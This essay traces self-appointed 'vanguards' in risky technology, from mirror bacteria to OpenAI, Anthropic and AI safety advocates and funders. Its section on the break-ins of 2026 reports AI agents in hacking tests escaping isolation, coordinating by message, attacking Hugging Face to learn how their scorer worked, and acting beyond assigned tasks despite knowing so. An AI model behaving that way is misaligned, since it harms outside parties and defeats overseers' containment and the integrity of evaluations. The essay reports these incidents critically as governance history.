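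Some scientists thought the warning was premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Others doubted that a mirror bacterium could find enough food, because so many molecules in nature would have the wrong form for it. The technical report had already argued that some common nutrients have no mirror form and would feed ordinary and mirror bacteria alike. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism was a remote prospect and that fear of one should not hold back useful chemistry.

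### Why people listened

Hardly anyone had to give up much to forgo mirror bacteria, because no company sold them, no laboratory was close to making them, and few careers depended on the attempt. By contrast, the flu researchers had finished papers, staff and grants to protect, and they could plausibly claim that their work would save lives. The disagreement over mirror life fits this explanation, because it has been sharpest over the mirror-image molecules that some laboratories already make and hope to turn into medicines.

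The timing also made openness safer. In 2011 the board had to decide whether to release instructions that already existed. But the scientists who warned about mirror life could publish their reasoning for anyone to criticise, because knowing about the danger would not help anyone build the organism for years. Like other vanguards, they appointed themselves, but they asked for no control over the subject and left action to funders and governments.

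The size of the possible harm may have mattered as much as the lack of money. Mirror-image molecules could serve most of the uses of a mirror bacterium more safely, so the balance of risk and benefit looked unusually clear. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributed.

It is also too early to call the restraint a success, because nobody can break it yet. If the necessary tools become cheap, a single group could end the restraint by going ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The American ban covers only federal funding. Universities that receive such funding must report dangerous work funded by others, but a company using its own money could still legally try to make a mirror cell in the United States.

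## AI companies founded to keep AI safe

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria concluded that nobody should make them. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they decided to build it themselves. They expected someone else to build it soon if they didn't, and thought they would be more careful.

Many physicists joined the atomic bomb project for a similar reason, fearing that Germany would build one first. They worked for a government, which kept control of the weapon. The AI companies raised private money, so they had to convince people that investors would not end up in charge. They did this mainly through written promises, many of which are now old enough to check.

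### The case for building it first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that when it came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests.

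In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave a reason why it had to build AI itself. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI argued that it had to be at the leading edge of the field to influence how AGI affected society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Burja and Lerangis drew much the same lesson from the atomic scientists, whose good advice governments had often ignored.

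Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published the fullest statement of the argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The paper gives four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only with capable models. Researchers also need to see how each method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from experiments on large models. Such models are expensive to train, so a company that wants to study them needs investors and, sooner or later, products.

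Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. The company said that if the problem proved nearly impossible, its job would be to show this and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop. But it also warned that a hopeless situation might look like an easy one until very powerful systems existed. This admission is awkward because the people deciding whether to sound the alarm would lose a great deal of money by doing so, and might have only ambiguous evidence. The flu researchers of 2012 had a milder version of the same problem.

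### Does another careful company speed up the race?

One objection is that a careful company adds competition, which makes every company hurry. Suppose a careless company is certain to build AGI first and has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company then joins the race, with a one in four chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Without any extra haste, the overall risk falls to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30%, or 25%. But if haste adds more than five percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

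Nobody knows the real figures, and *Core views* did not estimate them. In *Anthropic*, his public notes on the essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that it ignored incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a company claiming it would resist them needed to explain how. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

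Anthropic could point to some restraint. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google hurried to respond, and Anthropic began offering Claude a few months later. Its restraint may have delayed the race by a few months. But several of its founders had already done a great deal to start the race by working out the "scaling laws", which showed that larger models trained on more data would predictably improve, and by leading the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

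The best evidence for the vanguard argument is that competitors copied Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic published rules for handling dangerous models in September 2023, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top." Critics who built no models might not have had this influence, although companies are more willing to copy a policy than a delay.

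People who distrust existing AI companies have kept founding new ones. DeepMind's founders worried about safety and asked Google for an ethics board when they sold the company. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, and Anthropic's lost confidence in OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI and later started xAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. By then at least five AI companies had founders who cited safety as a reason for starting them. Each group may have had a defensible case on its own, but together they look like an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which a risky step becomes more likely when any one of several groups can take it alone.

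### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenAI first held back a model in February 2019. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs of English, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, looking for signs of misuse between releases.

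The report released with the full model was fairly reassuring. Readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. Outside researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on by itself. After nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

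The experiment also showed how briefly a company could keep control of a model. Connor Leahy, a student, tried to copy the full model but decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI and others. His decision did not keep a copy from the public, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

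OpenAI was right that cheap machine-written text would become a problem, but it expected the problem too early, with GPT-2. Delaying the model's release did little harm and gave researchers some practice at judging a model before it became public.

OpenAI promised in 2015 to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, but it later became more secretive. It sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without publishing the model, and in 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The Charter had warned that safety would mean publishing less, so OpenAI was not simply breaking its promise. But secrecy now served both safety and profit, and outsiders could not tell how much each motivated it.

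### Who controls OpenAI?

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI limited investors' returns, to 100 times the investment for the earliest investors, and left the non-profit's board in control. Under the Charter, OpenAI's main duty was to humanity. Altman defended the arrangement in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that without a limit the company would have a reason to chase unlimited profits and might release something catastrophically dangerous.

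On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of these employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

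The evidence is mixed on whether this was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust and found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him from returning. They also refused to explain their decision properly. Their duty to humanity gave no particular person the right to an explanation, and the employees and investors who wanted one had far more influence than the public.

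In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to intervene. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring that October, which removed the limit on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit). It also kept the right to choose the corporation's directors, although at first nearly the same people sat on both boards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the deal in return for binding safety commitments. These included an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026),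 which cites Politico.

The company's stated aims changed as well. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reports that the version for 2024 was a single sentence that no longer mentioned safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring. The founding announcement also exists in two versions. The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) calls for AI to be distributed as widely "as is possible safely", while the version on OpenAI's website has "as possible". These changes all removed words that critics could have held the company to, though none of them proves that it became less careful.

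OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This would typically apply when the other project had a better than even chance of success within two years. An early page on OpenAI's website had described its mission simply as building safe AGI, but the Charter, which contained the promise, also counted helping someone else succeed. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a project was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and it never invoked the clause. New principles that the company published in April 2026 left it out, as Euronews (2026) reported. That month Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing it widely so that nobody held the ring. Concentrated power is a reasonable worry about helping a single rival win, but it was equally reasonable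 in 2018, when OpenAI was much further behind.

Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of turning a charity he had helped to fund into a business. He also had a competing interest, since his company xAI was a rival of OpenAI. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI because of evidence emerging in court. The coalition argued in its letter, announced in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), that the deal did not adequately protect the non-profit's mission or its billions of charitable dollars.

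### Anthropic's trustees and its promise to pause

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of control with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly two months before OpenAI's crisis. The trustees own no shares in the company but elect some of its directors, and the plan was for that number to grow to a majority. They chose their first director in May 2024, and their choices became a majority in April 2026. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees have not had to attempt what OpenAI's board did in 2023, so nobody knows whether they could dismiss a chief executive whom the staff and investors wanted to keep.

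The promise to pause was more concrete. In *Core views*, Anthropic had said it would soon commit to building models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which sorted AI systems into levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. Anthropic deserves credit for naming an event that would make it stop, which most vanguards have never done.

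Anthropic then revised the policy several times. In October 2024 it gave itself more freedom in how it met the standards. In May 2025, as it prepared to apply stricter security to a new model for the first time, it narrowed the range of thieves that the security had to stop. In February 2026 it abandoned its promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors did. Under the new version, the company would delay a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

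Kaplan may well be right that a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little. But competitors were also racing in 2023, when the company made the promise, and some people presumably chose to work for Anthropic or support it partly because of that promise. The new condition also leaves a lot of room for judgment, since a company that thinks it is second need not stop, and several companies can think so at once. In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. These may be more useful than a promise it would not have kept, though readers of the reports cannot make the company stop either.

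### Holding back Mythos

Two months later, Anthropic showed that it could still hold a model back. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to about fifty organisations that build or protect important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla reported fixing 271 of them in Firefox.

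This case for holding a model back was much stronger than the one for GPT-2, because the danger was specific and defenders could use the delay. But the delay was short, whereas it had taken six months for anyone to publish a copy of GPT-2. Bloomberg reported within two weeks that a small group of outsiders had got access to the model through a contractor. By the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on its hacking tests, and OpenAI was already selling a version of GPT-5.5 with safeguards.

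Anthropic also decided who got the early protection. Most of the first partners were large American companies, and the European Commission reached an agreement for access only in early June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). No public body chose the list, although it affected whose computers would be safe first. The usual justification for a vanguard is that an emergency leaves no time to consult public bodies, and that may have been true here.

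The release got governments' attention, as *Core views* had predicted evidence from large models would. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land attributes concern in Washington and Brussels to Mythos, and notes that the order resembled a mandatory scheme Trump had revoked in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The companies praised the order, which was more favourable to them than an earlier draft that had allowed 90 days for the voluntary review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the reduction as the industry's "latest victory".

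Restraint will probably cost Anthropic more from now on. On 19 November 2026 it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. On the first day of trading, the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price, a pause that reduced its value by a tenth would cost shareholders about $175 billion. The offering may improve accountability in one respect, because a listed company has to tell investors about serious risks and they can sue if it misleads them, though they would be suing over their own financial losses.

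### The break-ins of 2026

To build dangerous AI carefully, a company has to be able to keep it under control during testing, whatever promises it has made. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, while AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) were taking a test of hacking ability. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part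 anyway.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customers' material. But people were alarmed that OpenAI had not noticed it had lost control. By its own account, OpenAI learned this days later from Hugging Face.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on the premises. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also disclosed that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some editorial decisions. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation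 of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's taking credit for an independent investigation on such terms, and wanted the kind of access that American crash investigators have, imposed by law if necessary. METR has also called for fuller investigations, with staff interviews and the ability to run all the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

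In October METR reported on a separate three-week examination, in which it also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored agents working inside the company. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

Other companies had similar failures. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, and Google confirmed break-ins by its Gemini model. The Indian Express reported that Gemini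 had broken into systems at three companies.

These cases give little support to the idea that a company founded for safety can be relied on to contain the AI it builds. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about such dangers for years, but their precautions failed in the same summer as those of Meta, which was not founded to make AI safe. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

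But the number of incidents does not show which company is the most careful. A company that runs more hacking tests has more chances to fail, and one that searches its records thoroughly will find more failures to report. A careless company might report no incidents because it never looked for them. The incidents also do not show that the world would be safer if OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, since other companies would probably be running models of their own.

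AI companies' hacking tests also bear an uncomfortable resemblance to the virus research of the 2010s. Companies run these tests partly to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it, and they often switch off its safeguards to get an accurate result. Virologists made dangerous flu strains for a comparable reason. In both cases, an experiment meant to reveal a danger could itself cause harm, and people outside the laboratory bore some of the risk without agreeing to it.

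### California and the White House

The July attack drew in state officials, who could act without being asked. A group of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta, who had approved the company's restructuring less than a year earlier, opened an investigation and then sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

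California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had made public.

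No court has yet tested these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The reply is partly fair, given what happened at Anthropic, Meta and Google, but it does not explain the difference between 80 and 27.

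The fines would be small for OpenAI. Bonta wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the foundation and the corporation, so 10,000 violations by both would cost at most $50 million. He has also asked the judge to take away any profits from the alleged violations and to order the company to change how it works. An order to change how it works would matter more than the fines, because OpenAI could not revise it as it had revised its Charter.

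The federal government has taken a gentler approach. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outsider to check them too, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing any problems. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety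 commitments*, accurately described as keeping to self-regulation.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

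An auditor with real access could discover much that METR did not have time to find in six days. But the companies will hire the auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please them. American accounting firms had the same problem, and after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a regulator to inspect their work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

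## AI safety advocates, their funders and the public

Many of the people who now want governments to restrain AI companies once made plans that did not involve governments. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded the Singularity Institute with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he expected a private research team to design a "seed AI", a program that would keep improving itself until it far exceeded human intelligence. When the institute became a tax-exempt charity, he wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to bring this about directly.

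The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2024) explained that its founders at first wanted to build such an AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, now called alignment. Yudkowsky had come to see superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as a mortal danger, but he still thought a small team should build it.

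One of his reasons was that he thought time was short. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes forecasts he made around 2000. He expected the institute to create safe AI in five to twenty years, probably eight to ten, and a war to be fought with nanotechnology before 2015, but neither happened.

### The pivotal act and the promise to hand back control

By about 2015 Yudkowsky favoured a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task. He and his colleagues called such a task a "pivotal act", meaning an action that permanently and greatly improves humanity's prospects. In one of their examples, an AI copies the brains of fifty researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do 500,000 person-years of alignment work in the time rival projects have to do one year's work. In Yudkowsky's best-known and cruder example, the AI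 destroys all the world's graphics chips, which companies use to train AI, though he said this was not what he had in mind.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015 to 2023, tried to explain why a few people should have so much control. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but since none existed, he argued, the job of ending the immediate danger would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He thought these people were morally obliged not to decide how the future should go. Once the danger was over, they should pass the larger decisions to some process that left room for moral progress and didn't lock in anyone's present opinions, including their own.

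Soares had thought harder about giving power back than most vanguards have. But he named no date or event that would trigger the return, and nobody outside the group who could insist on it. He relied mainly on the researchers' character, arguing that anyone able to solve alignment would probably be wise enough to give up the power, and that the serious researchers he knew took moral humility for granted. Advocates of the guardians Dahl described gave similar assurances. A group able to stop everyone else on earth from building AI could also ignore a request to step down.

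In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai returned to an argument he had been having with Yudkowsky since 2004. Dai thought MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI was bad even if alignment turned out to be easy, because a small team working quickly and in secret could never be justifiably confident enough to switch the system on. He argued that a careful team would never do so, which made the plan pointless, and that going ahead anyway would be reckless. He compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs, let the whole field check them, and discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. He added that most of the world would have refused permission if asked, and that the plan had inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

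A reader replied that listing the plan's faults was not enough, because every alternative might be worse. A large international project would have most of the same faults, and if it waited for the world to agree, someone else would build the AI first. The reader also doubted that MIRI's plan had started a race, since few people in the industry expected it to succeed. Yudkowsky's talks about superintelligence were more likely to have started one. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, first came across the idea in one of those talks, and Yudkowsky later introduced him to an investor. The distinction between the plan and the talks seems right, but it means that Yudkowsky helped to recruit the competitors by warning about superintelligence.

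People who were there disagree about how far MIRI meant to carry out a pivotal act itself. One person who had spent years around its researchers remembered a group trying to solve a technical problem and build a field. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that an outline MIRI published in 2017 was not its own plan, and that MIRI wanted to help whoever eventually built such a system. By then it had little choice, because the leading methods needed enormous amounts of computing power, which a small charity could not afford.

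Some people who shared the fear also objected. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that an institution does harm just by being willing to carry out a pivotal act, and that this harm may outweigh the act's benefit or prevent the act. Rivals who learn of such a plan have a strong reason to hurry. The essay still argues for a large change of course, but one made by humanity as a whole.

### Bostrom on openness and black balls

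The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked on the unilateralist's curse, made the circle's concerns respectable in universities. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguished the control problem, which is how to make AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

Bostrom argued that publishing code and research would probably make the control problem worse, because the leading developers will be closely matched if everyone has the same algorithms. Suppose the last stage of safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead can do it only by letting a less careful rival finish first. A small lead is also a problem if the safe version of a system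 runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one.

But a close race also makes it less likely that one small group will capture the benefits, which was Elon Musk's stated reason for wanting OpenAI to be open. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and goals rather than general secrecy, and wanted outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many feared a concentration of power. Bostrom was right that close competition makes pausing harder, as Anthropic showed in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause whatever its rivals did. But secrecy has not prevented close competition. Several companies caught up with OpenAI even though it had stopped publishing its most important methods.

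Bostrom stated the vanguard argument in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagined that Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. A ban on physics would have made students wonder about the reason for it, and some would have worked it out.

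Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade.

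Bostrom thought that general protection against black balls would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. He claimed only that nobody could reasonably be confident the hypothesis was false, not that it was true. That is a weak justification for universal surveillance, which would itself be extraordinarily dangerous in the wrong hands. Bostrom also listed more modest measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. These are much easier to defend, and the case for them doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

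### Closed meetings and a few funders

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity led by the physicist Max Tegmark, invited AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a long weekend. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says that the media were not admitted and that nobody could repeat what a speaker had said without permission. The organisers wanted people to speak frankly, and some researchers would probably have been embarrassed to discuss superintelligence in front of reporters. Afterwards, according to Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. The field was so small that one donor could pay for a large part of it. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* says the institute set aside $6 million of Musk's donation for the most promising proposals.

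The institute held a second invitation-only conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. It produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation. Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed them, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. The National Institutes of Health had enforced the biologists' rules, but no agency or funder enforced these principles. Within a few years Musk, Altman and Hassabis were running rival companies in the kind of race the principles were meant to prevent.

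Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff were close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the grant announcement that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. Even with this disclosure, an outsider could reasonably wonder whether anyone in this circle could judge the others impartially.

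Sam Bankman-Fried, another large donor to effective altruist causes, invested about $500 million in Anthropic before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Scientific societies have run similar fellowships for decades, and the programme denied directing the fellows' work. Still, the public had no say over the donors, whose decisions could change what the whole field worked on.

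### Ideology and power

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the beliefs of AI safety advocates and their funders are the main problem. The acronym in the title of their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). They traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that a vision of enhanced posthuman beings had motivated both the people racing to build AGI and many of those warning about it. In their view, this vision drew money and attention away from people harmed by existing AI systems. They also argued that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, and preferred AI built for specific tasks.

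The history partly supports them. Dai proposed an alternative to MIRI's plan, which was to breed more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection and have them solve the problem. MIRI's 2024 account mentions that Soares and Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. But the origins of a belief do not determine whether it is true, and the acronym groups people who want to stop the race with people who want to win it. It also explains little about Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who became alarmed late in their careers and had no long attachment to these movements.

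Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, made a friendlier criticism in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns when hiring and awarding grants, and tries to keep some research and models from the public. Ngo thought it did this more than most advocacy groups because its members felt unusually responsible for the outcome and expected everyone else to act too late.

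Outsiders cannot see motives, so they sensibly distrust anyone who is gathering power. Ngo gave the backlash against closed models and billionaire funding as examples. He also described a trap in which people who believe they must ensure a good outcome try to control others, the others resist, and the resistance makes the first group more worried and more controlling. He recommended informing the public, guarding against concentrated power, and caring more about whether officials are competent than about whether they already agree.

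Some readers found this hard to accept from an employee of OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any charity. One advocate replied that public legitimacy and competent officials would not be enough, and that the movement would need something closer to its own people in power. A later reviewer thought Ngo had underestimated American party politics, because any issue prominent enough to produce laws is also likely to divide the parties. None of these replies shows that his description was wrong. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) later told an effective altruist conference that the movement had entered a new phase and had to think harder about society and politics.

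### The letters of 2023

By then the advocates had already begun to address the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and calling on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bloomberg Businessweek's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* contrasts it with the mostly cheerful Puerto Rico letter, whose signatories thought AI might help eradicate disease and poverty. The 2023 letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control. Its signatories wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make decisions about such systems.

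More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory announced a pause. Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, had registered his own AI company that same month. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He had once planned to act without governments, but in *Time* he proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

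MIRI changed its priorities too. Its leaders had decided by 2020 that their main research programme had largely failed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy, aimed at an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us" but knew of no better plan. If governments were not ready for a halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

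MIRI had addressed mainly technical audiences for most of two decades, so it had hardly tested the vanguard's premise that the public will not see the danger in time. When it warned people who knew nothing about AI, its staff were surprised by how sensibly those people reacted, and the premise looked weaker than expected.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

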